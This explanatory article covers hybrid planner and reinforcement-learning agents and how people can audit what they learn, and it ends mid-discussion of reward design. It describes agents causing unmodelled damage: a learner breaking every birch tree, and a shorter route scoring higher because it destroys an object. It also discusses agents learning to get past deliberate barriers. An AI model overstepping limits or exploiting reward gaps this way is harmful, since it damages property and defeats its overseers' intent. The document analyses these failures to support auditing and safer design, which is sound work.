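# Symbolic planners that choose what to learn and reinforcement learners that acquire the skill: trust and transparency

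## How a planner and a learner divide the work

A symbolic planner searches through written facts and rules for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A reinforcement learner tries actions and gradually settles on behaviour that earns more reward. In one family of hybrid systems, the planner also determines what the learner practises. When the planner finds no route to a goal, or a step in a plan fails, the system sets up a training task for the missing skill, trains the learner on it, gives the planner a symbolic description of the new skill and plans again. Researchers have tested these systems mostly in gridworlds, video games and simulated robotics.

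Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *SPOTTER* that people mostly write planning models by hand and that human error easily spoils them. Reinforcement learning needs no such model, but it tends to take millions of attempts and often produces behaviour that transfers poorly to other tasks. Their system, also named SPOTTER, combines the two methods and starts learning only when planning fails.

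### Facts, operators and plans

A planner takes a list of facts as input. Each fact applies a predicate, a symbol for some property or relation, to particular things, such as blocked(door) or holding(agent, key). A symbolic state specifies whether each fact is true or false. An operator is a symbolic action with preconditions, the facts that must hold before the agent uses it, and effects, the facts it should make true or false.

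*SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the operator for making an iron pickaxe in the crafting game Craftax. Its preconditions are a crafting table and a furnace already in place, a stone pickaxe in the inventory, and at least two units of wood, one of iron and one of coal. Its effects add an iron pickaxe and remove one unit of each material. The operator does not specify which keys to press or where to stand.

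*LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the bookkeeping in one line. If *s* is the set of facts that hold before the action, then afterwards the set is

s′ = (s − eff⁻) ∪ eff⁺

The planner deletes the facts that the operator removes, adds the facts that it brings about, and leaves the rest unchanged. This way of writing actions goes back to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971, and most current planners accept it in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). SPOTTER's operators can also leave a fact unknown.

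A plan is a sequence of operators in which each operator's preconditions hold when it is applied, and after which the goal facts hold. SPOTTER's planner finds one by brute-force search. It applies every usable operator to the starting state, then every usable operator to each resulting state, and so on until it reaches a state with the goal facts. A finite list of facts allows only finitely many states, so if the search runs to its end without reaching the goal, the operators as people have described them are not sufficient. The conclusion is limited to those descriptions because the planner has no other access to the world.

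### Reward, policy and value

Reinforcement learning works at a finer level of detail. A state is the raw situation, such as the exact cell and heading of an agent in a grid, or the pixels on a screen. The actions are primitive, like "forward" or "turn left". After each action, the environment moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness, and returns a number called the reward. Together, the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards form a Markov decision process.

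What the agent learns is a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state (or assigns a probability to each action). To compare policies one needs the value of a state, meaning the total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

v(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

E stands for the average over any randomness involved. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With SPOTTER's setting of 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 at the start, so a policy that takes longer to reach the goal scores lower than one that goes straight there.

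SPOTTER learns by a method known as Q-learning. It keeps an estimate q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*, and after every step it corrects the estimate:

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α[ r + γ max q(s′, a′) − q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that error each update corrects. Early in training, the agent often acts at random to find out which actions lead to reward. Later, it mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

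Reinforcement learning struggles when rewards are rare. *SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) takes its main test from *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the best play through the first room takes more than 200 primitive actions. The room gives only two rewards, one for picking up a key and one for opening a door. A plain deep Q-network, which is a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table of estimates, often scores 0 because random play rarely reaches the key. A planner helps because it can split a long task into short ones, each with its own reward that takes fewer actions to reach.

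### The detector and the skill

Two components connect the planner and the learner. The first is the detector, a function that takes a raw state and returns the symbolic facts that hold in it. Many raw states give the same facts. For example, the agent may stand in any of a dozen cells while blocked(door) stays true. The second is a mapping from each operator to a skill, which is a policy with a start condition and a stop condition. The literature also uses the terms "executor" and "option". The planner picks an operator, the linked skill moves the agent, and the detector shows whether the operator's effects have occurred.

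According to Sarathy and colleagues, this works only if a skill can start in every state where the detector reports the operator's preconditions and stops exactly when the detector reports the effects. They assume this holds for all the operators they supply at the outset. The assumption ensures that a plan that is correct on paper also works in the gridworld, where the agent could otherwise follow the plan and still fail to get a door open.

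In most of these systems, people supply the detector. Lyu and colleagues assume that a suitable perception module exists, and for the Atari game they wrote custom code that locates the avatar, the skull and the ladders on the screen. The avatar counts as having the key if two boxes overlap. In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues take the symbolic facts directly from the interface to their Minecraft-like world, because they were not studying scene description. This is a fair simplification for research, but it means that these experiments do little to test the detector, which the rest of the system depends on.

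Even a perfect detector misses whatever its predicates don't cover. Zabounidis and colleagues give the example of an agent that must collect iron. The predicate has(iron) covers the inventory but not the agent's health or the position of enemies, so a skill that rushes to the ore counts as successful even if it leaves the agent badly hurt beside a hostile creature. Their remedy is to train skills in sequence and count the rewards of later skills towards earlier ones, so that collecting iron recklessly earns less reward if it causes trouble later. The incentive to stay healthy then shapes the policy but does not appear in the operator, so an auditor who reads only the operator would miss it.

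### A ball in front of a locked door

SPOTTER's main puzzle runs on MiniGrid, a platform for two-dimensional gridworlds with keys, doors and balls. The puzzle has two rooms with a locked door between them. The agent and the key start at random places in the left-hand room, and the goal is open(door).

In the planner's description of this world, the agent moves by going to objects, and there are no grid cells or actions such as "forward" and "turn left". Each operator comes with a skill that the researchers programmed by hand. When nothing blocks the way, four operators are enough: go to the key, pick it up, go to the door, and use the key.

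Suppose a ball is directly in front of the door. The fact blocked(door) is true at the start, and every operator for going to the door requires it to be false, so the planner needs an operator that makes it false. The description of "pick up" doesn't mention doors, so the planner still treats the door as blocked while the agent holds the ball. The operator for putting the ball down leaves unknown whether any door is blocked afterwards, which is sensible, since the agent might put the ball back where it was. But the planner can use an operator only if its preconditions are among the known facts, so it still can't use any operator for going to the door, and the search ends without a plan.

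The agent can pick up a ball and put it down, so its primitive actions are enough to clear the doorway. But the description written for the planner has no operator whose stated effects include "the door is no longer blocked", and the agent has no skill that reliably achieves this effect.

### From failed plan to new plan

A system of this kind handles such a gap in a cycle, which in its plainest form has six steps.

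1. The planner searches for a plan from the present facts to the goal. If it finds one, the agent carries it out, one skill after another.
2. The system reaches an impasse. Either no plan exists, as with the ball, or an operator has run and its stated effects have not appeared.
3. The system sets a learning task. It fixes a subgoal, the set of facts that the new skill should bring about, by looking for states from which the planner already has a route to the goal, and it turns that subgoal into a reward.
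4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward, using the primitive actions.
5. The system writes a new operator. The subgoal becomes its effects, and the conditions under which the policy does well become its preconditions. Operator and skill enter the skill library, the stock that the planner draws on.
6. The planner searches again with the larger library.

SPOTTER repeats this until it completes a run without an impasse. The new operator stays in the library, and the planner can use it for other goals in the same environment. This reuse is much of the attraction, because a learner that trains a policy from scratch for one goal would usually have to start over for the next.

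Actual systems don't separate the steps cleanly. SPOTTER trains its subgoal learners while a separate policy is still exploring, and they all learn from the same experience. SCALAR adds a correction step between training and planning. A large language model first proposes the operators from the game's manual, but the preconditions and quantities it proposes may be wrong. Once a skill has its first successes, the language model receives the records of those attempts and revises the operator to match what happened. If the revision changes anything, the skill is trained again under the new description.

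### Practising named subtasks and discovering missing ones

Systems that share this general shape differ in who decides what the abilities are.

In the scheduling design, people have already named the subtasks, and the planner schedules practice on them. Lyu and colleagues' SDRL is the clearest case. For the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, they wrote a symbolic model with six locations, including the middle platform, the lower left ladder and the key. The model yields 13 subtasks, such as getting from the middle platform to the right door while carrying the key. The planner proposes a sequence of subtasks, and a controller trains a deep Q-network on each. A meta-controller then scores each subtask by how well its training went, with a heavy penalty for those that keep failing, and the planner uses these scores to look for a better sequence.

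Over ten runs, the agent reached the full 400 points for the room after about 1.5 million samples. A hierarchical Q-network without a symbolic planner could not reach that score reliably at around 2.5 million. The agent learned ten of the 13 subtasks and used seven in its final plan. The other three subtasks proved too hard to learn, and the planner dropped them. The planner therefore chose which subtasks to pursue and which to drop, but it could not add new ones because the list was complete before training began.

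The discovery design has no such list. SPOTTER belongs here, and Sarathy and colleagues contrast it with SDRL and PEORL, the framework SDRL grew out of, neither of which creates new operators. Goel and colleagues build discovery into a larger agent that must craft a pogo stick while its world changes without warning. They define a novelty as an aspect of the environment that the agent can neither recall nor derive from its knowledge, and they sort novelties by their effect on the task. When planning or execution fails, the agent can explore with the operators it has, and it can also use reinforcement learning to acquire a new skill. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, apply the same idea to simulated robot manipulation. When an operator is missing or has stopped working, their system learns candidate operators alongside the policy, with an extra reward for reaching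 states that its own model predicts badly.

These systems invent new actions using only the predicates they were given. SPOTTER adds operators but leaves its list of facts unchanged, and the imagined operators in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* also reuse existing predicates. Goel and colleagues call their agent's stock of representations a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. If nobody had written the predicate "blocked", SPOTTER could not have described the problem of the ball in those terms or included an unblocked door in a subgoal.

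SCALAR does not fit fully into either group. Its planner schedules training by picking the first untrained skill in a plan, but the list of skills comes from a language model and changes along the way. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) describes a related system, NEXUS, that has no planned order. A symbolic rule selects a skill afresh at every step, and all the skills train at once, so NEXUS hardly has to choose which skill to acquire next, which is the planner's main contribution elsewhere. That choice also doesn't arise in the same way when people demonstrate the skills. In *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025), Lorang, Lu and colleagues obtain both the operators and the skills from as few as five demonstrations, without trial and error, so the people who choose the demonstrations decide what the machine learns.

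This difference affects what a reviewer can check before approving such a system. A reviewer of SDRL could have gone through all 13 subtasks before the first training run and struck out any that looked dangerous. A reviewer of SPOTTER could have read the goal, the predicates and the initial operators, but not the operator the system later added.

### Transparency, interpretability, reliability and trust

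Papers on these hybrids claim several benefits at once. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, write that decision-making systems need interpretable behaviour to gain the user's trust. Claims like this involve at least four separate properties.

Transparency concerns what someone can inspect. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework from the US standards institute that is now under revision, defines it by the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. Interpretability concerns what a person can understand. A printout of a network's weights is as transparent as anything could be, and nobody can read it. (NIST keeps a further word, explainability, for accounts of how a system reached a decision, and ties interpretability to why it did so and what the decision means to the user.)

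NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". A subtask can be interpretable without being reliable. One of SDRL's subtasks was to get from the lower right ladder to the left of the rotating skull, a label that is clear to anyone who has seen the screen. But the success rate on this subtask climbed to 0.9 and soon afterwards fell back to 0, which Lyu and colleagues attribute to the instability of the deep Q-network.

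Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as a person's attitude: the expectation that an agent will help them reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour, because an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Another widely cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us* connects the two by treating this willingness as an intention that a person forms after weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Willingness to rely is the more useful sense for a system that acquires new skills, because someone eventually has to let it use one.

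People can trust automation too much as well as too little. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do, and call the mismatches overtrust and distrust. Their example of misplaced reliance is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and ran aground because the crew did not step in. A readable plan could improve calibration by showing people where a system is weak, or worsen it by making an unreliable skill look well considered. SDRL's experiments don't show which happens, because they measure scores, samples and success rates rather than trust. The argument for interpretability rests on the authors' judgment of how easily a reader can follow the figures. The literature also uses "trust" for a measure that doesn't involve people. The TDM framework computes a trust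 score from the performance of a plan's subtasks and ranks plans by it.

Separating the four properties makes the main claim for these hybrids narrower and easier to test. The symbolic half lets an auditor inspect the choice of what to learn by reading the goal, the operators, the point where planning failed, and the facts that the new skill should bring about. The learned half stays opaque, so the auditor has to judge the policy by what it does. Goel and colleagues draw much the same distinction within their agent, between a knowledge base of explicit facts and rules and a separate store of knowledge spread across neural network weights.

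In practice, the division is not quite as clear. SPOTTER's policies are tables of estimates with no neural network, so every number can be inspected, but there are so many that they are hard to interpret. The detector, which supplies the planner with its facts, is a more serious complication. An auditor can check a hand-written detector like any other program, but when a system has learned its detector from images, the entry "blocked(door)" in the planner's log is itself the output of a neural network.

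## Deciding that an ability is missing

An impasse can have several causes. When the ball blocks the door, the planner is stuck because it has no operator for clearing the doorway. A plan can also fail because the agent's facts are out of date, because an operator's description no longer matches what its skill does, or because the right skill exists but often fails. A builder has good reason to rule out these other causes first, since training a new skill is usually the slowest response and adds to the part of the system that people find hardest to inspect.

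Goel and colleagues give their pogo-stick agent a procedure for deciding that an ability is missing. The agent works in Polycraft, a Minecraft-like world, where it fells trees, mines diamonds, taps rubber and trades with other characters while a rival competes for the same materials.

### Comparing predictions with observations

The agent first requests a plan. If the planner returns none for a goal that should be achievable, the agent treats the failure as a possible sign of novelty. If there is a plan, the agent works through its operators one at a time. Before each one, it checks that the preconditions hold in the latest symbolic state. It then runs the skill and compares the state it observes with the one predicted from the operator's stated effects. For example, if breaking a tree should add a log to the inventory but the agent has no more logs than before, it records the missing effect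 and the operator involved.

Goel and colleagues distinguish four types of novelty:

- A prohibitive novelty leaves the agent without any plan that works, although a working plan would exist if the agent could represent the new aspect. For example, the traders have moved to a side room, and the agent can't plan its trades until it finds them.
- An obstructive novelty makes a skill fail. Trees that used to break by hand now break only if the agent is holding a tool.
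- A beneficial novelty allows a shorter plan than any the agent had before. A new character, the supplier, hands over a finished pogo stick for nothing.
- A nuisance novelty neither blocks the task nor shortens the plan. The supplier is there but has nothing useful to offer.

The same change can move from one type to another. A supplier who sells a pogo stick for the usual ingredients gives the agent no advantage while crafting works, but if the crafting operator stops working, the agent needs the supplier to finish the task. The type therefore describes how a change affects this agent on this task, and the agent still has to find the cause.

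### Cheap repairs before training

What the agent does next depends on where the mismatch appeared. In outline, the repairs run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. Correct the facts. If a precondition that should hold does not, the agent updates its facts from the latest description and plans again. A thief may have taken the wood since the agent made its plan.
2. Revise the effects. If a skill runs and only some of its stated effects appear, the agent rewrites the operator to match what happened and plans again.
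3. Search the known operators. If none of the effects appears, the agent can plan around the failed operator or repeat it in case the failure was accidental. It can then look for a precondition that nobody wrote down, try other operators on the same object, or try similar objects.
4. Train a new skill. Reinforcement learning looks for another way to bring about the failed operator's effects.

When the planner finds no plan, the agent has no failed operator to repair. It first explores, for instance by entering other rooms or opening the safe, and calls the learner only if it still has no plan.

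This order helps an auditor because the first three repairs change facts or operators, which a person can read and reverse, while the fourth adds a neural network. If training came first, the learner could spend hours working around a single wrong fact, which would stay in the knowledge base. A log showing that the first three repairs failed is also the best evidence that the ability is missing. *NovelGym* (2024), a testbed for agents of this kind, includes a hybrid agent with a shorter procedure. If an action fails and the agent can't solve the task, it sets up a reinforcement learning problem. This is simpler to build but gives an auditor less evidence that training was necessary.

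The log has to show which repairs the agent tried, because the implementation differs from the outline. To save time, Goel and colleagues skip the search for preconditions and for other operators whenever the failed operator has more than one parameter. In one test, the operator for collecting rubber from a tree tap stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap instead. The agent knew how to break things, but the failed operator took two parameters, the tap and the tree, so the agent never searched for this alternative and usually gave up. It succeeded only on the rare occasions when the rival chopped down the tree. The agent then had to break the tap to pick it up, and found rubber in its inventory.

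Readable repairs can be wrong too. In another test, the ingredients were spread over several identical chests. After finding rubber in one chest, the agent wrote an operator in which opening a chest yields rubber. It then assumed that every chest held only rubber and could not plan for the remaining ingredients, but an auditor who read the operator could spot the overgeneralisation at once. Goel and colleagues block this kind of revision for movement, because deleting the effects of a movement operator after one failure could leave the agent unable to plan a route anywhere.

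### Tests on concealed changes

The main evaluation used 288 novelties in ten categories. The developers knew 216 of them while building the agent, and a separate team kept the other 72 hidden. Each novelty was tested in three tournaments of 50 games and appeared after the first 5 to 20 games of each tournament. The researchers compared a purely symbolic agent with versions that added a neural model of other characters' behaviour, the skill learner, or both. "Correct detection" below is the share of tournaments in which the agent reported a novelty after it appeared and raised no false alarm before then.

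| Version of the agent | Goal reached after a known change | Goal reached after a concealed change | Correct detection, known | Correct detection, concealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic only | 67.7% | 57.1% | 83.8% | 79.9% |
| With model of other characters | 67.0% | 57.2% | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| With skill learner | 69.0% | 61.3% | 85.9% | 81.0% |
| With both | 65.0% | 54.7% | 88.1% | 89.6% |

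The skill learner improved performance by about four percentage points on the concealed changes and one on the known ones. These gains are small, and each version had only one run because runs took a lot of computation, so some of the improvement could be chance. The drop from known to concealed changes is also hard to interpret. Goel and colleagues note that the concealed changes all came from three categories (environments, goals and events), which may be harder or easier than the other seven.

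Correctly deciding that a skill is missing doesn't guarantee that training will supply it. A separate test in a simpler gridworld used four changes that the researchers had designed so that symbolic repairs alone would not be enough. Adding the learner raised the share of games in which the agent made the pogo stick from 0% to 59% in the best case and from 5% to 10% in the worst.

The version with both additions did worst at reaching the goal. The researchers' explanation is that the learner's exploration changed the world, which made other characters behave differently, and the behaviour model then flagged this as another novelty to explore. Rare false alarms also accumulate over a tournament. The behaviour model raised them in only 3 of 150 unchanged games, but two of the three tournaments had at least one.

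None of these scores measures whether the diagnosis was right. An agent gets credit for reporting that something is new and for finishing the pogo stick, even if it gets the cause wrong. In one test, the rival began to mine diamonds first, which could have left none for the agent. The symbolic agent didn't detect any change but still coped well, because its planner happened to put diamonds early in the plan.

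### Repairing the model instead

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes a second system, HYDRA, built on a different assumption about what is likely to be wrong. HYDRA responds to surprises by correcting its planning model and does not train new skills. Its models include continuous processes, such as the flight of a bird in a version of the game *Angry Birds*.

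HYDRA simulates its plan in the model, carries out the plan in the world, and measures how far the two sequences of states diverge:

C = (1/n) Σ γⁱ ‖ observedᵢ − predictedᵢ ‖

Here *n* is the length of the observed sequence, and the term between the bars is the distance between the observed and predicted states at step *i*. As with rewards, the discount factor γ gives later steps less weight, here because small sensing and rounding errors build up over time.

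Some divergence is normal, so the designer sets a threshold by hand for each environment. The threshold is 0.009 for balancing a pole on a cart, which the model describes almost exactly. The bird game uses a rougher score. It adds 50 for each pig whose survival or death the model predicted wrongly, plus the error in the bird's maximum height. The threshold there is 10, so a wrong prediction about one pig exceeds it. Unless HYDRA sees an unknown object, it acts on a divergence only when a monitor exceeds its threshold in more than three games in a row. It waits because Mohan and colleagues distinguish novelty, which is a lasting change, from the ordinary uncertainty of an environment. If a tree yields fewer logs than planned, that is ordinary uncertainty, and HYDRA plans again.

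Once it has detected a lasting change, HYDRA searches through small edits to the model, such as adding a fixed amount to one number. It simulates the old plan under each edited model and looks for a set of edits that brings the divergence below the threshold. An auditor can read the result as a statement about the world, for instance that gravity is now stronger, which is easier to inspect than a new policy. The statement may still be wrong, since a bird could fall short because gravity is stronger or because the launch is slower, and the search can only change numbers that the designer has marked as repairable. HYDRA also has no remedy if the agent lacks a skill. A builder could sensibly try model repair first and train a skill only when no acceptable edit explains the failure or yields a plan.

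### Choosing an existing skill to practise

Sometimes the agent has the right skill, but the skill fails too often. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that has a planner and a library of skills, and can practice in its free time between tasks. Practice improves the robot's choice of settings, such as where to grasp an object or how fast to sweep, but doesn't change the skills themselves.

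A robot that always practises the skill that fails most often could spend all its free time on something impossible. In one task, for example, the robot must leave a ball on a sloping table. Placing the ball there directly always fails because it rolls off. The solution is to put a ring on the table first and place the ball inside it.

Kumar and colleagues rank skills by how much practice would help with the tasks that people set. The robot estimates each skill's current success rate, predicts the rate after one more attempt, and calculates what that would do for its plans. If the successes are independent, the chance that a plan works without replanning is the product of the rates:

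P(plan succeeds) = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

If a plan needs two skills that succeed 90% and 50% of the time, both will succeed 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). If practice would raise the first skill to 95% but leave the second at 50%, the robot should practise the first, even though it is already the stronger skill, because the plan's chance of success would rise to 47.5%.

In three simulated environments, this method needed less experience than seven alternatives, including always practising the weakest skill. On a real Boston Dynamics Spot robot, it raised the share of test tasks solved from 0% to 80% in the ball-and-ring setting after 240 skill executions, and from 53% to 93% in a playroom-tidying setting. The robot experiments tested only this method, with five runs and three test tasks per run, so the evidence that its ranking beats other ways of choosing skills comes from simulation.

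The ranking depends heavily on the goals. When the simulated robot had to put two toys into a bin, it practised sweeping them in about 110 times on average and never practised dropping one in. With one toy, it practised dropping about 306 times and never practised sweeping. The robot infers what matters from the tasks it has received so far, so an auditor should examine that history as well as the success rates. The method also assumes that practice never makes a skill worse, but Lyu and colleagues' skull subtask collapsed during training.

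### Wrong diagnoses and their signs

Goel and colleagues report one case in which the agent trained a skill to get round a problem it could already solve. A new species of birch appeared that gave no rubber, while oaks still did. When the planner chose a birch, the operator for collecting rubber failed. The agent only had to go to an oak, but this operator also took two parameters, so the implementation skipped the search that might have led there and moved on to the learner. The learner found a policy that broke every birch. With only oaks left, the planner could no longer choose the wrong tree. Goel and colleagues offer this as evidence of the learner's flexibility, but the agent had also misdiagnosed the problem as a missing ability, and its destructive solution would have been scored as a success.

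A faulty sensor can lead to the same kind of mistake. The Polycraft agent treats the description from its interface as accurate and overwrites its own facts to match. That is reasonable in a simulator, but if a robot's camera keeps reporting blocked(door) after the ball has gone, every attempt to clear the doorway will appear to fail, and the system may train a skill it already has. One sign of a faulty sensor is that several otherwise unrelated operators involving the same predicate start failing together. Another is that a second sensor, or a view from a different angle, gives a different reading. HYDRA's rule of waiting for repeated failures filters out temporary noise, but a permanently broken sensor causes repeated failures just as a lasting change in the world does.

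The evidence on perception is not encouraging. When Goel and colleagues tested an image-based novelty detector on its own, it raised a false alarm before anything had changed in 34.1% of tournaments. On Kumar and colleagues' real robot, noise in perception and control caused some successes to be recorded as failures, and vice versa. The robot still improved, so learning can tolerate some of these errors, but they also affect its estimates of which skills are weak.

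SPOTTER's exhaustive search can establish that its operators allow no plan, but when a planner stops at a time or memory limit, a plan may still exist. Mohan and colleagues note that planning in the richer language HYDRA uses is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a plan exists. After a failed search, HYDRA's agent observes again and, if necessary, chooses another task, which is safer than concluding that a skill is missing.

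The planner's log can reveal this error if it records why the search stopped. Running the search again with more time, or with a different planner, is a simple way to check. Without this check, the error is easy to miss, because a newly trained skill may shorten the plan enough for the planner to find it within the limit, making the training seem necessary.

### Barriers that should stay in place

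Some obstacles are there on purpose. One example novelty in the Polycraft evaluation is a new fence that blocks access to trees. The agent is right to get past it in the game, but someone who fences off trees outside a game usually wants to keep others out. The four novelty types don't distinguish deliberate barriers from other obstacles, because they concern only the effect on the agent's task.

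In a system that learns missing skills, a designer cannot protect a barrier just by leaving out the operator that would remove it, because the missing operator creates the impasse that starts training. Leaving it out does work in an ordinary planning system, where the agent can do only what its operators allow.

Suppose that in SPOTTER's puzzle, a caretaker has put the ball in front of the door to keep it shut. If the designer omits any operator for clearing the doorway, the search fails, and the system sets out to learn how to make blocked(door) false. If the designer instead writes a rule that blocked(door) must stay true, the system can compare the rule, before training, with the facts that the new skill should bring about. The two conflict, so it can report that the goal is off limits and ask a person what to do. The explicit rule gives a better diagnosis because it lets the system distinguish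 a missing action description from a forbidden outcome.

It is safer for a rule to prohibit an outcome than one way of reaching it, because "Never pick up the ball" would still allow a robot to push the ball aside. The rule also needs a suitable predicate and a detector that reports that predicate correctly. Comparing the rule with the intended effects won't catch side effects such as the felled birches; preventing those requires limits during training.

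The larger weakness is that people can prohibit only what they foresee. Breaking trees was an ordinary, permitted action in Polycraft, and nobody would have thought to protect the birches. No rule would cover a new fence either. A cautious system would ask before training to get past an unfamiliar barrier, but asking gives up some of the autonomy that makes these agents attractive. That tradeoff is probably not worthwhile in a game, but it usually is in a building with locked doors.

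### A record for the blocked door

A reviewer can challenge a diagnosis only if the system keeps the evidence behind it. The record below shows this section's checks applied to SPOTTER's puzzle. The entries on the second reading, the prohibitions and the untried operators were added for illustration.

| Entry | Blocked door |
|---|---|
| Goal | open(door) |
| Versions in use | The predicates, operators, skills and detector at the time of the failure |
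| Relevant facts and source | blocked(door) is true according to the gridworld's detector; a second reading agrees |
| Type of impasse | No plan found; no skill has failed, so there are no predicted effects to compare |
| How the search ended | It covered every reachable symbolic state and hit no time or memory limit |
| Gap in the operators | Every operator for going to the door needs blocked(door) to be false, and no operator has this as a stated effect |
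| Known operators tried for unlisted effects | Not yet: putting the ball down leaves it unknown whether the door is blocked |
| Relevant prohibitions | None stated; a person should confirm that the ball is not there on purpose |
| Diagnosis | Prohibitive; either a missing skill or an incomplete operator description |
| Next step | Move the ball with the existing skills and observe the door; propose training if it is still blocked |

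The conclusion that an ability is missing is provisional while the agent still has untried operators. SPOTTER starts learning when its search for a plan fails. Under the repair order of Goel and colleagues, the agent could first pick up the ball, put it down and check the door. If the ball ends up clear of the doorway, blocked(door) becomes false and the planner can continue with its existing operators. If the ball ends up back where it was, the case for training a new skill is much stronger.

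## Turning the missing ability into a goal and a reward

If the agent has tried its existing skills on the ball and the door is still blocked, the system has to define a new training task with a starting point, a condition for success and a reward. Rewarding the agent only for reaching the final goal, open(door), would make rewards too rare, since the agent would also have to find and use the key by chance. The planner already has skills for everything after the doorway is clear, so a better training task ends as soon as the planner can take over.

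### Working backwards from the open door

SPOTTER finds that stopping point by exploring. The agent takes primitive actions, at first at random, and after each one the detector outputs the current facts. If the system has no stored plan from those facts, the planner searches for one. Eventually the agent happens to pick up the ball and put it down out of the way. It is then in a plannable state, one from which the planner has a plan to the goal. The plan uses the same four operators as the plan for the puzzle without a ball.

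The system next works out which facts in that state the plan depends on. It does so by regression, which means going through the plan backwards from the goal. For each operator, starting with the last, it computes

needed before = (needed after − effects) ∪ preconditions

In the goal, the operator's preconditions replace the facts it will bring about. Sarathy and colleagues give the resulting subgoal but don't describe every operator in full, so the steps below fill in plausible preconditions for picking up and using the key.

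1. The goal is open(door).
2. Using the key opens the door, so open(door) drops out. Beforehand, the door must be locked, and the agent must face it and hold the key.
3. Going to the door makes the agent face it, so that fact drops out. The agent must be in the same room as the door, and blocked(door) must be false.
4. Picking up the key puts it in the agent's hands, so that fact drops out. The agent must face the key with its hands free.
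5. Going to the key makes the agent face it, so that fact drops out too. The key must be in the same room and unblocked, and the agent must not already hold it.

The paper's subgoal contains seven facts. The door is locked and not blocked, the agent is in the room with both the door and the key, its hands are free, it doesn't hold the key, and it is next to the ball and facing it.

This subgoal differs from the reconstruction in two ways. It includes facing the ball, which has no obvious part in opening a door and isn't among the preconditions that Sarathy and colleagues list for going to an object. This requirement may come from some detail of the full operators, and it does little harm, since an agent that has just put down a ball will usually be facing it. The subgoal also doesn't require the key to be unblocked. Perhaps only doors can be blocked in this domain. If not, the learner could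 earn its reward by dropping the ball in front of the key. An auditor can raise both questions before any training because the subgoal is a short list of facts with a known origin.

Regression produces a set of facts at every step, so a four-step plan gives four subgoals, and SPOTTER starts a separate learner for each. One practises clearing the doorway. Another practises the whole sequence up to standing at the locked door with the key. They all use the same rule for the reward:

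r = 1 if every fact in the subgoal holds after the action, and 0 otherwise

Nobody has to write a reward for moving balls. Regression also gives the smallest set of facts from which the plan works, so the skill can stop in as many states as possible, which makes the subgoal easier to reach. But this also means the reward depends only on what the plan needs. If there were a vase beside the door, the learner would get a reward of 1 whether or not it knocked the vase over. SPOTTER's new operator does treat every fact outside the subgoal as unknown once the skill has run, so the planner won't assume the vase is still standing.

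The derivation also depends on chance. The agent explores at random until it reaches a plannable state, and the plan from that state determines the subgoals. A different random walk could lead to a different plan and therefore different training tasks, so an auditor who wants to repeat the derivation needs the state and the plan as well as the final list of facts.

### A penalty for dead ends

The planner has no plan at the start of SPOTTER's puzzle, whereas *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) studies the case in which the planner has a plan but an operator in the plan fails. The agent makes pogo sticks in a 12-by-12 gridworld modelled on Minecraft, and the researchers change the rules while it works. At the start of each training episode, the agent follows its plan up to the failed operator, and the learner takes over from there.

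The obvious goal is any state with the failed operator's effects. RAPid-Learn also accepts states with the effects of later operators, if those operators require the missing effects. In one test, trees no longer yield logs, but the agent can scrape planks directly from them. The agent needs logs only to make planks, so a state in which it has planks also counts as a goal.

For each action, the learner receives one of three rewards:

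| Result of the action | Reward |
|---|---|
| A target state from which the planner has a plan to the goal | +1000 |
| A target state from which the planner has no plan to the goal | −350, and the episode ends |
| Any other state | −1 |

The −1 encourages the learner to be quick. The −350 is there because some actions are irreversible. Crafting consumes materials, so an agent might obtain the missing item but use up other materials that the pogo stick also requires, leaving it unable to complete the task.

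A dead end needs a large penalty because the learner can otherwise lose fewer points by ending the episode early. Suppose the learner loses one point per step, an episode may last 300 steps, and the learner hasn't yet found a solution. If it wanders until time runs out, it loses 300 points. If reaching a dead end stopped the episode without a penalty, the learner could get there in ten steps and lose only ten points. A penalty of 350 points makes the dead end worse than wandering. That penalty would be too small if the limit were 1,000 steps, so a builder has to choose the penalty and the time limit together.

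### When the shorter route does damage

Neither the bonus nor the penalty covers damage that leaves the plan intact. Suppose two routes lead to the same target state. One takes 30 steps and harms nothing. The other takes 18 steps but breaks an object for which the planner has no predicate. Without discounting, the learner earns

harmless route: 1000 − 29 = 971

damaging route: 1000 − 17 = 983

The last step earns the bonus instead of losing a point, so the learner loses 29 points without the damage and 17 with it. Causing the damage therefore scores 12 points higher. The −350 penalty doesn't apply, because the planner still has a plan to reach the goal and the facts it reads are the same with or without the damage.

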